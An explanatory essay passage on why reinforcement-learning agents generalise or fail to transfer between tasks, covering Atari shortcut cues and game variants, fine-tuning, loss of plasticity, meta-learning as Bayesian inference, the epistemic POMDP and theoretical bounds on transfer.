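Here $d^\pi$ describes how often the policy visits each state. The advantage $A(s,a)$ is how much better action $a$ is than the policy's average choice in state $s$. A state the agent never visits has zero weight in the average over states, so the reward gives no training signal for the policy's actions there.

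Suppose the room has about 170 states and a good route from a fixed start passes through 20 of them. A policy could choose any of the six actions in each of the other 150 states and still earn the full return, which is the only measure that training uses. That makes $6^{150}$ different policies, or more than $10^{116}$.

Training a neural network on the route also changes what it would do off the route, because the same weights produce its actions in every state. The change is sometimes useful, since similar states often call for similar actions, but it is a side effect, and training doesn't test it against any reward. *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues, 2022) notes that there is no formal guarantee on the quality of a deep network's predictions in states it never encountered in the source task.

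Training also narrows the set of states the agent visits. An untrained agent wanders over most of the left side of the room. Once it makes the right move 99% of the time, about 82% of its episodes follow the 20-step route exactly, so it rarely gets new evidence about anything else. When it succeeds every time, the advantages of the actions it takes fall to around zero and learning nearly stops. Some algorithms slow this narrowing by continuing to train on stored experience, but they usually keep only recent experience. In a large game, the agent never sees most of the states at all. *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) lists this incomplete exploration among the root problems that limit generalisation.

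Further training on the source task can therefore make a policy worse elsewhere. In *Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Ada, Ugur and Akin (2021) trained simulated robots under one set of physical conditions and tested them under others. For example, they trained a one-legged hopper with a torso mass of about 3.5 units and tested it with masses from 1 to 9. The score on the source task did not predict the score on the targets. When the target was far from the source, earlier snapshots of the policy often did better than the final one. Ada and colleagues suggest choosing a snapshot by testing on tasks that lie between source and target, which requires some idea of how the target will differ.

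### Memorised moves and shortcuts

In the early Atari benchmark, as in a single room with a fixed start, an agent could earn reward by memorising a list of moves, because the games ran identically whenever it pressed the same buttons.

Researchers now usually add "sticky actions", which means that with probability 25% the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of taking the new one. A memorised list of actions fails if the previous action repeats when it needs to change. If a route has ten points where the action must change, the list works with probability $0.75^{10}$, or about 6%. The agent therefore has to respond to what is on the screen.

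An agent can still respond to the wrong thing, because any cue that always accompanies the real cause of reward works equally well in training. In Pong, the player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and the computer's paddle follows the ball's height. An agent can therefore judge where the ball is from the opponent's paddle, and many do. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) explain in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that this shortcut is hard to find by inspecting the network. Maps of the parts of the image that influence the agent highlight the ball and both paddles, which is consistent with sensible play. The shortcut shows up only when the game is changed, for instance by making the opponent stand still while the ball travels towards the agent. This version should be no harder, but the agents' scores collapse.

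Delfosse and colleagues built more than 200 such variants of Atari games by overwriting values in the console's memory. Most make the game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, one variant stops all the cars. In Kangaroo, another removes the monkeys and falling coconuts. An agent trained on standard Freeway has never seen a road full of stationary cars, so its training reward did not determine how it should act there.

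Agents were trained with several algorithms for 200 million frames, using sticky actions, and tested on 15 game variants. Even the most robust algorithm, IMPALA, lost more than half its score on ten of them. About 130 people each practised a game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played its variant for 15. People improved on the variant in 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse on Bank Heist and clearly worse on Ms. Pac-Man, whose variant has a new maze.

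The comparison somewhat overstates the typical gap. Delfosse and colleagues chose the 15 variants partly because most agents did badly on them and the researchers expected people to cope. People also played the variant last, so some of their gain may come from practice. Neither point explains why an agent that has mastered Freeway would fail to cross the road when the cars are stationary.

The same ambiguity can affect what an agent pursues. In the game CoinRun, for example, some agents ran to the end of the level instead of to the coin.

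### Which parts of a network could carry over?

An agent trained on one task may learn several things that are useful on another: how to perceive the screen, possibly how the game behaves, how to explore, how valuable each situation is, and which actions to take. A single score on the target task can't be used to tell which of these failed to transfer.

Gamrian and Goldberg (2018), in *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, separated perception from action choice. They trained an agent on Breakout, in which the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. They then drew shapes in the background without changing the ball, the paddle or the rules. The shapes were a fixed rectangle, a square that moved between three positions, a set of green lines, and diagonal stripes on the left of the screen.

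When Gamrian and Goldberg altered the images in Breakout, the trained agent's score fell from about 300 to almost nothing. They then trained a second network to translate each altered image back into one that looked like ordinary Breakout. The original agent played from the translated images without further training.

| Change to the background | Original game | Altered game | Altered game, images translated |
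|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rectangle | 302 | 3 | 362 |
| Moving square | 302 | 0 | 300 |
| Green lines | 302 | 2 | 300 |
| Diagonals | 302 | 0 | 338 |

So the agent could still choose actions well, but its perception had failed. Gamrian and Goldberg trained the translation network on screens collected by an untrained agent, so it needed no skilled play. But they chose which version of the network to keep by checking the agent's score in the altered game, so the procedure did use some reward from that game.

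Better perception alone does not prepare an agent for changed rules. Delfosse and colleagues also tested agents that receive a list of objects and their positions instead of raw pixels. Colour changes barely affected these agents, but most gameplay changes still lowered their scores sharply. The best of these agents, which chose actions with decision trees, lost less than 30% of its score on nine of the 15 games.

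Training perception on a wide range of images does not always help. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning Through Adaptively Pretrained Visual Encoder* (2025) compared ways of preparing the visual part of an agent for Atari Boxing. A network with random starting weights adapted better than one trained to classify photographs from ImageNet. The suggested reason is that the classifier had learned to pick out one main item per image, so the agent tended to overlook its opponent.

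Value estimates are the most fragile part, because each one depends on everything that may happen afterwards. Suppose the floor of the key-and-door room becomes slippery and each move fails half the time. With a discount factor of 0.99, a state 20 moves from the exit was worth about 0.82. It is now worth

$$\left(\frac{0.5 \times 0.99}{1 - 0.5 \times 0.99}\right)^{20} \approx 0.67$$

Every value estimate along the route is now wrong, although the best action in each state has not changed. Rusu and colleagues note more generally that changing rewards or dynamics in only a few states can alter values across the whole task. Algorithms such as the deep Q-network (DQN) choose actions by comparing value estimates, so errors that differ between actions can also change their choices.

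Knowledge of an environment's dynamics should still apply when the goal changes. If the exit in a maze moves, walls still block the agent and a key still opens the door. But a DQN doesn't represent these facts separately from the goal. It learns only how much reward to expect from each action, which depends on both the dynamics and the old goal. An agent that learns to predict the next state can reuse its predictions for a new goal, at least in the states it has explored.

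An agent rarely learns useful exploration habits from a single fixed task. Searching for a key, for example, helps only if the key's location varies. If the key is always in the same place, the agent does best by going straight there, and training gradually removes the random moves that would have led it to a key elsewhere. An agent that starts a new task with this policy may explore less than an untrained agent, which Ada and colleagues give as a reason for negative transfer.

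An agent's choice of actions transfers best when the new task gives the network the same kind of input and has the same rules. Its perception may transfer in part, but its value estimates usually need relearning.

### Further training on a variant

When a policy fails on a new task, the usual remedy is fine-tuning, which means continuing to train the same network on the new task. Gamrian and Goldberg tried this on their altered versions of Breakout, with 60 million frames of training on each. They updated the whole network in some runs, and froze certain layers or reset them to random values in others. At best, fine-tuning took as long as training from scratch. On the version with the fixed rectangle, networks trained from scratch reliably passed 300 points, while the pretrained ones struggled to reach 200. Fine-tuning also failed on the driving game Road Fighter. An agent trained on the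 first level scored zero on every later level, and further training did not restore its driving skills.

Rusu and colleagues obtained more encouraging results with variants that the original designers had made for human players. They used all 72 versions of three games. Space Invaders has 32, which combine five changes, such as faster bombs and invisible aliens. Breakout has 24, which differ in the width of the paddle, the scoring rules and the player's control over the ball. Freeway has 16, which differ in traffic density, vehicle speeds and the penalty for being hit.

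The researchers trained an expert from scratch on each version of a game for 200 million steps and used its score as the standard for that version. They then took the expert trained on each basic game and tested it on the other versions, first without further training and then after 10 million steps of fine-tuning. As a control, they trained an agent from scratch on each version for 10 million steps.

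Without further training, the basic experts usually did worse than an expert trained on the variant, but they showed some transfer. Their results were strongest in Breakout, where they beat the agents trained on some of the timed versions. After fine-tuning, in most cases they scored higher than they had before and higher than the control agent.

The effect of one change to the game often depended on which other changes were made with it. A policy that copes with fast bombs and with invisible aliens separately may still fail when the two are combined. The visible size of a change was also a poor predictor of its effect on transfer. The "difficulty" switch in Space Invaders only widens the player's cannon, but it had one of the largest effects.

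The basic game was often not the best source, especially for variants with several changes. An agent that randomly picked one of the three best experts from other variants in each episode had a median score above 40% of the standard in all three games. This beat the basic expert, but finding the best three requires trying many policies on the target first.

Several differences could explain why fine-tuning helped here and not in Gamrian and Goldberg's experiment. The designers' variants mostly reuse the same images, so the visual features the network had learned may have stayed useful. The two experiments also used different algorithms. Rusu and colleagues searched for good settings separately for each variant and reported the best three agents. They also measured the benefit after a short period of training, when a head start matters most, whereas Gamrian and Goldberg trained long enough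 for an agent starting from scratch to overtake the fine-tuned one.

How well a single task works as a source also depends on how tightly the network fits it. *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (2018) found that DQNs overfit to the version of a game they train on. Suitable regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting every detail of its training data, improved both zero-shot performance and fine-tuning on other versions of the game.

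### Loss of plasticity

Earlier training can also damage a network's ability to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. A network that has lost plasticity learns a new task slowly or badly, whether or not it retains its old skill. This differs from forgetting, where a network loses its old skill while learning a new one.

One cause is easy to see in the units that make up many networks. Such a unit computes

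$$h = \max(0,\; w \cdot x + b)$$

where $x$ is its input and $w$ and $b$ are weights that training adjusts. If $w \cdot x + b$ is below zero for every input, the unit outputs zero and so does its gradient. Training then can't change its weights, and the unit stays inactive unless its inputs change. Long training can leave many units in this condition. Weights can also grow so large that ordinary updates barely alter what the network does.

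In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare and colleagues (2023) trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of photograph apart. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a network with no hidden layers. The tasks did not get harder, so the network had become worse at learning.

*Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abbas et al., 2023) reports the same problem in agents that cycled through a series of Atari games. As training went on, fewer of the network's units were active and the gradients shrank. Switching to units that keep a signal for both positive and negative inputs reduced the problem considerably.

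These experiments involve many changes of task, so they don't show that one source task always has this effect. Loss of plasticity and a lack of exploration may each have contributed to the slow fine-tuning in Breakout, though Gamrian and Goldberg attributed it to overfitting. A researcher could help separate these explanations by restoring the agent's random exploration without changing its weights, then checking whether it learned as fast as a new network.

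### Early methods for reusing a network

Progressive networks avoid both forgetting and loss of plasticity by never retraining the old network. For each new task, the designer freezes the existing network and adds a new one beside it. The new network receives the game screen and the frozen network's internal signals, which it can use or ignore. *Progressive Neural Networks* (2016) tested this on Atari, with Pong, River Raid and Seaquest as sources. Transfer was positive in eight of 12 target games and negative in two. Ordinary fine-tuning of a whole network gave positive transfer in only five.

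Training on one or a few games can help an agent learn a quite different game when the method protects what the network has learned and leaves room to learn more. However, the network grows with every task, and the agent still has to train on each target game.

Actor-Mimic, which Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov published in the same year, trained one network to imitate expert agents on several games, then used its weights as the starting point for a new game. This clearly sped up learning in Breakout, Star Gunner and Video Pinball, but not in every game. Actor-Mimic already used more than one source task, but neither method reliably overcame a poor match between source and target.

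### From Breakout to Pong

Breakout and Pong look different, and their paddles move in different directions, but both require the player to line up a paddle with a ball. *Human-like generalization in a machine through predicate learning* (Doumas, Puebla and Martin, 2018) uses the two games to compare people, DQNs and DORA, a model of human reasoning.

DORA first plays 250 games of Breakout at random and compares objects on the screen. From these comparisons it forms relations such as "right of" and "above", without any reward. It then learns by reinforcement which move to make when each relation holds. For example, it learns to move the paddle right when the ball is to the paddle's right.

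To play Pong after learning Breakout, DORA matches the moves in the two games. Moving right in Breakout corresponds to moving up in Pong, since each increases the paddle's position along the axis on which it moves. The rule "if the ball is right of the paddle, move right" then becomes "if the ball is above the paddle, move up". DORA played its first game of Pong well, with no training on it. The DQN played badly, as did other networks given the same simplified description of objects as DORA. After the networks had trained on Pong, they could no longer play Breakout well, while DORA still could.

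This first study had only two human players, both beginners, so it is weak evidence about people in general. In a fuller version in 2022, people played one game for 50 minutes and the other for 10, and their skill transferred in both directions. After its random play, DORA learned Breakout in about 1,000 games, while the DQN trained on about 31,000. Despite the additional training, the DQN scored zero at Pong. After DORA had learned Breakout, the experimenters also disrupted the mechanism by which it attaches objects to relations, and it then failed to transfer its skill to Pong. This suggests that the transfer depended on the relations, though the disruption might have harmed its play in Breakout as well.

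DORA's designers, however, supplied a program that picks out objects, and they specified which relations mattered in each game. *Learning Relational Rules from Rewards* (2022) removed some of this help with a model that uses the rewards it receives to select suitable relations. The two games also suit the method unusually well, since one rule covers most of the skill in both.

Adults' long earlier experience also helps them at Pong, and DORA can benefit from earlier experience too. *Learning Relational Rules from Rewards* recounts that DORA could learn relations from still pictures of simple objects and then use them in Breakout. The zero-shot test is also especially hard for a DQN, because nothing in Breakout teaches it what the controls do in Pong. The test doesn't measure whether training on Breakout would have helped the DQN learn Pong faster.

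### Game agents built on pretrained models

In 2018, Doumas and colleagues knew of no other machine that could play a new video game using only what it had learned from another. Several can now play games outside their training, but they are trained on far more than one game. *Game-TARS* (2025) describes an agent pretrained on many kinds of game and tested on unfamiliar browser games, the shooter Doom and simulated 3D spaces. On most of the browser games, the agent came close to or beat human players, although the reported score was the best of at least five runs.

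*NitroGen* (2026) measures more directly what pretraining adds. Its agent is pretrained to imitate recorded play from a large collection of games. The researchers left one game out of pretraining, then fine-tuned the agent on a limited amount of play from that game. For comparison, they trained a network of the same design from scratch with the same data and computing budget. With 30 hours of play, pretraining raised the task completion rate by up to 52% in relative terms, though the benefit depended on the game and the kind of task.

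The variation between games persists in newer systems. *MHWA* (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained agent separately on five Atari games it had not seen, using 5,000 steps of expert play from each. On Gravitar, the agent's average score was 310.5, a little under halfway between random play (173) and a DQN trained on the game (473). Scores ranged from 272 to 375 across three repeats. The agent did relatively well on Pong and Yars' Revenge and worse on Robotank. The paper compared it with JOWA, another pretrained model, which ranks the two but doesn't show how much either gained from pretraining.

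Language models can also learn something general from games. *Orak* (2025) fine-tuned small models on recorded play from ten games, and they then did significantly better on two others, Super Mario and the number puzzle 2048. The results were less consistent on new scenarios within familiar games, where two models both improved on their starting versions in only three of five.

*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) warns against treating skill in one game as evidence of transfer to another, because a new game can change the goal and what the controls do as well as the visuals. It reports a case in which reinforcement learning raised success on two side quests kept out of training, from 34% to 80% on one and from 48% to 84% on the other. Both quests were in a game the agent already knew, so they tested new tasks within that game.

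These results don't refute the argument about single tasks, because a pretrained agent starts a new game with knowledge from other games. It has already seen many screens, controls and goals, so it doesn't depend on one game's rewards to separate the ball from the background. Most of the pretraining also consists of imitating recorded play, which shows the agent what to do in situations its own policy might never have reached.

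## Why does a broad training distribution change what is learned?

Breadth changes what an agent learns partly because a cue that happens to predict reward in a few levels usually stops predicting it in many. Suppose each level of a game contains a fork where the correct move is either left or right. Each level also has 1,000 irrelevant details with two possible values, such as red or blue walls and fast or slow music, and the generator sets each detail by a coin flip. A detail fits the training levels perfectly if one of its values always goes with "left" and the other always goes with "right".

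After one level, every detail fits. Each further level gives a detail an even chance of breaking the pattern, so the expected number that fit all $n$ levels is

$$1000 \times 2^{1-n}$$

If 1,000 accidental cues, such as wall colour, predict reward in one training level, and each has an independent 50% chance of doing so in each added level, about two should still work across ten levels. An agent trained on those ten levels could probably still earn the full return by following one of these cues. With 20 levels, the chance that any such cue remains is about 1 in 500.

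Lecture notes from ISTA, a research institute in Austria, give a version of this argument and show that the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of cues. To bring the chance of any accidental fit below 1%, the agent needs 18 training levels if there are 1,000 cues and 28 if there are a million.

Training on more levels can't rule out a cue that always agrees with the correct answer, such as the end of the level in CoinRun if the coin is always there. More levels can rule out a cue that agrees 95% of the time, but 20 may not be enough. Such a cue has a 36% chance of fitting 20 independently sampled levels perfectly, and a 0.6% chance of fitting 100.

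The count also depends on which rules the agent can learn. An agent that can combine details might go left whenever an odd number of the details in some group have their first value. There are about $2^{1000}$ such groups, so the expected number of accidental fits falls below one only after just over 1,000 levels. An agent that can store a separate answer for every level will always fit its training levels, however many there are.

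### A bound on the generalisation gap

The same reasoning gives a general bound. Let $\Pi$ be a finite set of policies whose returns lie between 0 and 1, and let the environment draw $n$ training contexts independently from $p(c)$. Write $\hat R(\pi)$ for a policy's average return on those contexts and $R(\pi)$ for its average over the whole distribution. For one policy chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, limits the chance that the training average is too high by $\varepsilon$ or more:

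$$P\left(\hat R(\pi) - R(\pi) \geq \varepsilon\right) \leq e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

But training selects a policy because it did well in these particular contexts, so the limit has to hold for every policy at once. The chance that it fails for at least one of them is no more than the sum of the separate chances, $|\Pi| e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

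$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) \leq \sqrt{\frac{\ln|\Pi| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

for whichever policy training selects. Lecture notes from UBC, the University of British Columbia, use the same two steps for supervised learning, where a program learns from examples with known answers.

For a set of $2^{100}$ policies, which is as many as 100 yes-or-no choices can describe, and $\delta = 0.05$, the numerator is $69.3 + 3.0 = 72.3$. The gap is at most about 0.43 with 200 training contexts and at most about 0.06 with 10,000. Halving the bound takes four times as many contexts.

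The derivation assumes that the designer fixes the set of policies before seeing the training contexts, and that the contexts are drawn independently. The distribution can take any form, but training and test examples must come from the same one, as lecture notes from the University of Washington point out. Because $n$ is the number of contexts, a thousand extra episodes in a familiar room do not reduce the bound.

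For a real neural network, the bound is too loose to be useful. A network with a million 32-bit weights can represent up to $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ policies, and guaranteeing a gap below 0.1 would take about 1.1 billion contexts. Networks often generalise from far fewer because training tends to find some policies much more readily than others, whereas the formula counts them all equally. *PAC-Bayes Control* (2018) replaces the count with a penalty for departing from a preference over policies that the designer sets in advance. This gives a guarantee for robot controllers in new environments, but again only those from the training distribution.

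The bound does not cover contexts outside that distribution. Suppose every key in training is red. One policy picks up keys of any colour, and another picks up red keys and avoids blue ones. Both policies have the same $\hat R$ and $R$, so adding more red-key rooms cannot distinguish them.

A guarantee for new kinds of context needs a further assumption, such as smoothness, which means that similar contexts have similar physics and rewards. *Block Contextual MDPs for Continual Learning* (2021) derives such a guarantee, a bound on error that grows with the distance between the training context and the new one. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, an agent's total discounted reward is at most 100. If the agent has learned the training context perfectly, the bound allows an error of about 5 at a distance of 0.1 and 99 at a distance of 2, where it guarantees almost nothing.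 Smoothness is plausible for the slipperiness of a floor but less so for the colour of a key, since colour could distinguish a key from a trap.

### What no-free-lunch theorems imply

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready developed in the 1990s, formalize the need for such assumptions. They show that any two learning or search methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems.

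In the game with the fork, the correct choices at the levels the agent has not seen could be any combination of "left" and "right". For every combination in which the agent chooses correctly at a given new level, there is another that differs only at that level, where the same choice is wrong. If all combinations are equally likely, the agent has a 50% chance of choosing correctly at any new level, whether it trained on ten other levels or ten million.

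This does not contradict the bound on the generalisation gap. If the answers are random, no policy in a small set will fit a large number of training levels, so the training score will also be close to 50% and the gap will be small. A set of policies large enough to fit random answers is too large for the bound to guarantee a small gap.

The no-free-lunch theorems imply that breadth can help only if some regularity connects the training tasks to the new ones. The tasks people care about are far from a uniform sample of all possible problems, so breadth can still be useful in practice, and some methods can still work better than others. In mazes, for example, walls stay in place and keys usually work the same way from one room to the next. Theories of transfer differ mainly in which regularity they assume.

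### Ignoring the variation or adapting to it

Training on many contexts can produce a policy that ignores the variation between them. This is the best outcome when the variation, such as the colour of the walls, doesn't affect the right action. It then helps if the network represents a red room and a blue room in nearly the same way, so that whatever it learns in one applies in the other. *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyses agents that face new visual distractions at test time. According to its bound, the generalization gap can be small only if the representations in training and at test are close.

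Ignoring the variation works badly if the right action depends on it. Suppose the room contains a red key and a blue key, and only one of them opens the door. Each is equally likely to be the right one, and nothing in the room shows which. A policy that always takes the red key succeeds in half the rooms. An agent with memory can take the red key, try the door and fetch the blue key if the door stays shut. It succeeds in every room, though it takes a few extra steps in half of them. An agent without memory that returns to the same square with the same key cannot tell that it has already tried the door.

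A broad training distribution rewards adaptation only if the agent can remember what has happened and has time to use that information. Otherwise, training on a wider range of hidden conditions may produce a compromise that suits none of them especially well. For example, domain randomisation can teach a robot either to ignore a simulator's friction setting or to estimate the friction as it moves.

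Showing the agent the context can remove the need for memory. If a sign on the door gives the colour of the right key, the agent only has to learn to read the sign. *A Research Agenda for Usability and Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that the context shown must contain enough information to tell the environments apart.

### Meta-learning as inference over tasks

Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many tasks so that it learns quickly within a new one. In the memory-based form, each round of training draws a task without telling the agent which one. The agent acts for many steps, often over several episodes, and keeps its memory between episodes. Training adjusts the weights to raise the total reward across rounds. At test time the weights stay fixed, so all the learning takes place in the memory.

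*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why this procedure approximates Bayesian inference, in which a reasoner gives each hypothesis a starting probability (the prior) and updates it as evidence arrives. The training distribution serves as the prior.

Suppose half of all slot machines pay out on 80% of plays and the other half on 20%. A network watches a machine and predicts whether the next play will pay. After one payout, Bayes' rule gives an 80% chance that the machine is a good one, so the chance of another payout is

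$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$$

A second payout raises the prediction to about 0.76. The network can learn this Bayesian rule from the sampled tasks without anyone programming it in. Among all the training sequences that begin with a payout, 68% continue with another, so a network that minimises its prediction error will predict 0.68 after a first payout.

The same holds for actions. Among the training rounds that share a given history, each task appears in proportion to its probability given that history. The action that earns the most reward on average across those rounds, including any reward gained by learning more about the task, is therefore the best action under uncertainty.

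Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested this on problems simple enough to have known optimal solutions. They used ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two machines with unknown payouts. After training, the networks' predictions and rewards were almost indistinguishable from those of the optimal strategy. The researchers could also map the networks' internal states onto the quantities a Bayesian would track, such as the number of wins and losses on each machine. This match is weaker evidence than the behaviour, because an untrained network often scored about as well on it.

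Ortega and colleagues point out that an agent learns to search only if it trains on many mazes, because with only one there is nothing to infer. Harlow's monkeys similarly learned to use the result of one trial to choose on the next. The form of the test also affects what is learned. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version in which the agent gets several unscored episodes before the one that counts. Because mistakes in those episodes don't affect the score, training favours thorough exploration first and exploitation afterwards.

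*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) applies the idea to tasks that differ much more than two slot machines do. It trains language-model agents on games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack, then tests them on others such as Mastermind and a maze. A fixed strategy for Blackjack is no use in a maze, so the agent has to learn how each new game works from its own attempts.

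On the Bayesian account, a perfect agent trained on 1,000 mazes would treat every new maze as one of those 1,000. It gives all other mazes a prior probability of zero, and Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the strength of the evidence, so their probability stays at zero whatever the agent observes. To generalise beyond the training mazes, a network has to depart from the strategy that is optimal for them.

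### The epistemic POMDP

A finite set of training contexts leaves the agent uncertain about new ones, even when it can observe the full state. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. The robot can read a map that shows exactly where they are, or look through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time. In the training zoos, it can learn to read every map perfectly, so reading the map earns more reward. If it then reads only 90% of new maps correctly, it would have done better to look through the windows, even though that was never the best strategy in training.

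The formal model is a partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the agent cannot see the whole state. Ghosh and colleagues consider all the MDPs that are consistent with what the agent saw in training, each with its probability given that evidence. At the start of each test episode, the model draws one of these MDPs and doesn't tell the agent which. This is the *epistemic POMDP*, so called because the hidden part of the state reflects the agent's lack of knowledge. If the prior is right, a policy's expected return at test time equals its return in this POMDP:

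$$J_{\mathcal{M}^{po}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M} \sim P(\mathcal{M}|\mathcal{D})}\left[J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the training evidence and $J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return in one candidate MDP.

The best policy for the POMDP can differ from the best policy for each MDP in it. In an example from Ghosh and colleagues' proofs, two worlds remain equally likely after training, and the agent chooses among three actions at each step.

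| Action | Reward in world A | Reward in world B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch 1 | +1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Switch 2 | −2 | +1 | −0.5 |

The best policy is always to choose "switch 1" in world A and "switch 2" in world B. An agent without memory should always stay, which is not the best action in either world. A method that chooses between the two worlds' optimal actions, or mixes them, cannot find this policy.

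The best policy is different for an agent that remembers its rewards. It can try "switch 1" once and then use whichever switch gives a positive reward. Over ten steps it earns 10 in world A and $-2 + 9 = 7$ in world B, an average of 8.5. Trying "switch 1" is still worthwhile in a two-step episode, where the average is 0.5, but in a one-step episode the agent should stay.

A policy can also be optimal in almost every candidate world but still be a bad choice. Suppose switching earns 1 in 99% of worlds and loses 200 in the rest, while staying earns 0. Always switching is optimal in 99% of worlds but loses about 1 per step on average. Choosing between switching and staying at random loses half as much.

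Standard algorithms tend to ignore this uncertainty. Ghosh and colleagues trained a DQN to label pictures of clothing, with a penalty of 1 for each wrong guess and up to 20 guesses per picture. On a new picture, the agent either got the label right immediately or repeated the same wrong guess until it ran out of guesses. If such an agent is right on 90% of new pictures, it makes two wrong guesses per picture on average. Trying the ten labels in order of likelihood would reduce the average to between 0.1 and 0.9. The training pictures gave the agent no reason to learn this strategy, because it had already learned their labels.

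Ghosh and colleagues' remedy, LEEP, trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises each for differing from a combination of all four. On new levels, LEEP did better than a standard algorithm in three of the four Procgen games tested and about as well in the fourth. This is limited support for the theory, because four policies are only a crude approximation of the full range of possible worlds.

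Broader training helps in this framework by ruling out candidate worlds. Once all the remaining candidates share an optimal policy, the agent no longer needs to know which one it is in. *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* (2021) proves that generalising across environments can, in the worst case, require an impractical amount of data, even when the environments look similar and each is easy to solve on its own. Its positive result also requires the environments to share an optimal policy, and covers only those with deterministic transitions.

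### Which directions the source tasks must cover

Another line of theory assumes that tasks share features. In *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020) consider supervised tasks with a common representation $h$ that turns each input $x$ into a short list of $r$ features, $h(x)$. In the simplest case, task $j$ combines these features with its own weights $\alpha_j$, so its output depends on $\alpha_j \cdot h(x)$. The learner estimates $h$ from the source tasks and reuses it for a new task, so it only has to learn the new task's weights.

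Together, the source tasks must use every feature that the target task needs. Suppose there are two features, the distance to a key and the distance to a guard, and every source task depends only on the distance to the key. A representation that measures the distance to the guard wrongly will then have the same training error as one that measures it correctly, and adding more tasks about keys would not help with a target task about guards. In geometric terms, the source tasks' weight vectors must span the directions that the target uses.

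Tripuraneni and colleagues measure how well the vectors span the space by a number $\nu$, which is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of $\alpha_j \alpha_j^\top$. For one class of models, with $t$ source tasks, $n$ examples of each and $m$ examples of the target, the extra error on the target is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{\frac{d r^2}{nt}} + \sqrt{\frac{r}{n}}\right) + \sqrt{\frac{r}{m}}$$

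where $d$ is the number of raw inputs. Two source tasks with weights $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ have $\nu = 0.5$. Two with weights $(1, 0.1)$ and $(1, -0.1)$ technically span the same space, but they have $\nu = 0.01$, so the part of the bound that depends on the source tasks is 50 times larger. Making up for this with data alone would take 2,500 times as many examples per source task, because the error falls only with the square root of $n$.

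If the source tasks are diverse and plentiful, only the last term matters. Learning from the target task alone would give an error of order $\sqrt{d/m}$. With 1,000 raw inputs and ten features, transfer therefore cuts the number of target examples needed by a factor of about 100, ignoring constants.

The theory assumes that inputs have the same distribution in every task. Reinforcement learning breaks this assumption because an agent pursuing a different goal visits different states. *Towards Understanding the Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning in Decision Process* (2025) extends the theory's guarantee to decision problems, with two main requirements. The new task's weights must be a linear combination of the training tasks' weights, and its inputs must be sufficiently related to the training data.

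*Sample Efficient Myopic Exploration Through Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Tasks* (2024) illustrates how a set of reward functions can span every direction and still not be diverse enough for exploration. For example, some of the rewards may lie behind a locked door. If the agent doesn't learn to open the door from any task, it never experiences those rewards, however varied they are.

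### From memorising tasks to solving new ones

The theory of shared features describes what a learner could gain from diverse tasks. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) examined what a network learns as the number of tasks grows. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict numbers. Each task was a hidden list of eight weights $w$. The network saw up to 16 examples, each pairing an input $x$ with an output $y = w \cdot x$ plus noise, and had to predict each output from its input and the earlier examples.

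Raventós and colleagues varied the number of different weight lists in training, $M$, and compared the network with two ideal strategies. One strategy knows the $M$ training tasks and treats every new problem as one of them. It averages their weight lists, giving task $i$ a weight proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \left(y_j - w^{(i)} \cdot x_j\right)^2\right)$$

so that tasks that fit the examples better count for more. This is the perfect Bayesian for the training set. The alternative is ridge regression, which calculates the weights from the examples and works for any task.

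With few training tasks, the network behaved like a Bayesian estimator that considers only the tasks in the training set. It did very well on those tasks and badly on new ones. With many training tasks, it behaved like ridge regression and solved new tasks almost optimally. The effect of training on more examples of the same tasks changed between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks (roughly 16,000 to 33,000). The extra examples made the network more specialised below this threshold and better at new tasks above it.

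This is surprising because, even above the threshold, a network that memorised its training tasks would have a lower training error than one that used ridge regression. The network also did better on new tasks than a version of the Bayesian strategy with deliberately blurred memories of the training tasks, so it wasn't simply remembering those tasks imprecisely. Raventós and colleagues suggest that something in the training process favours the general solution. In support of this, weight decay, which penalises large weights, lowered the threshold, though it also made performance worse. Making a small network larger raised the threshold, presumably because it could then memorise more tasks.

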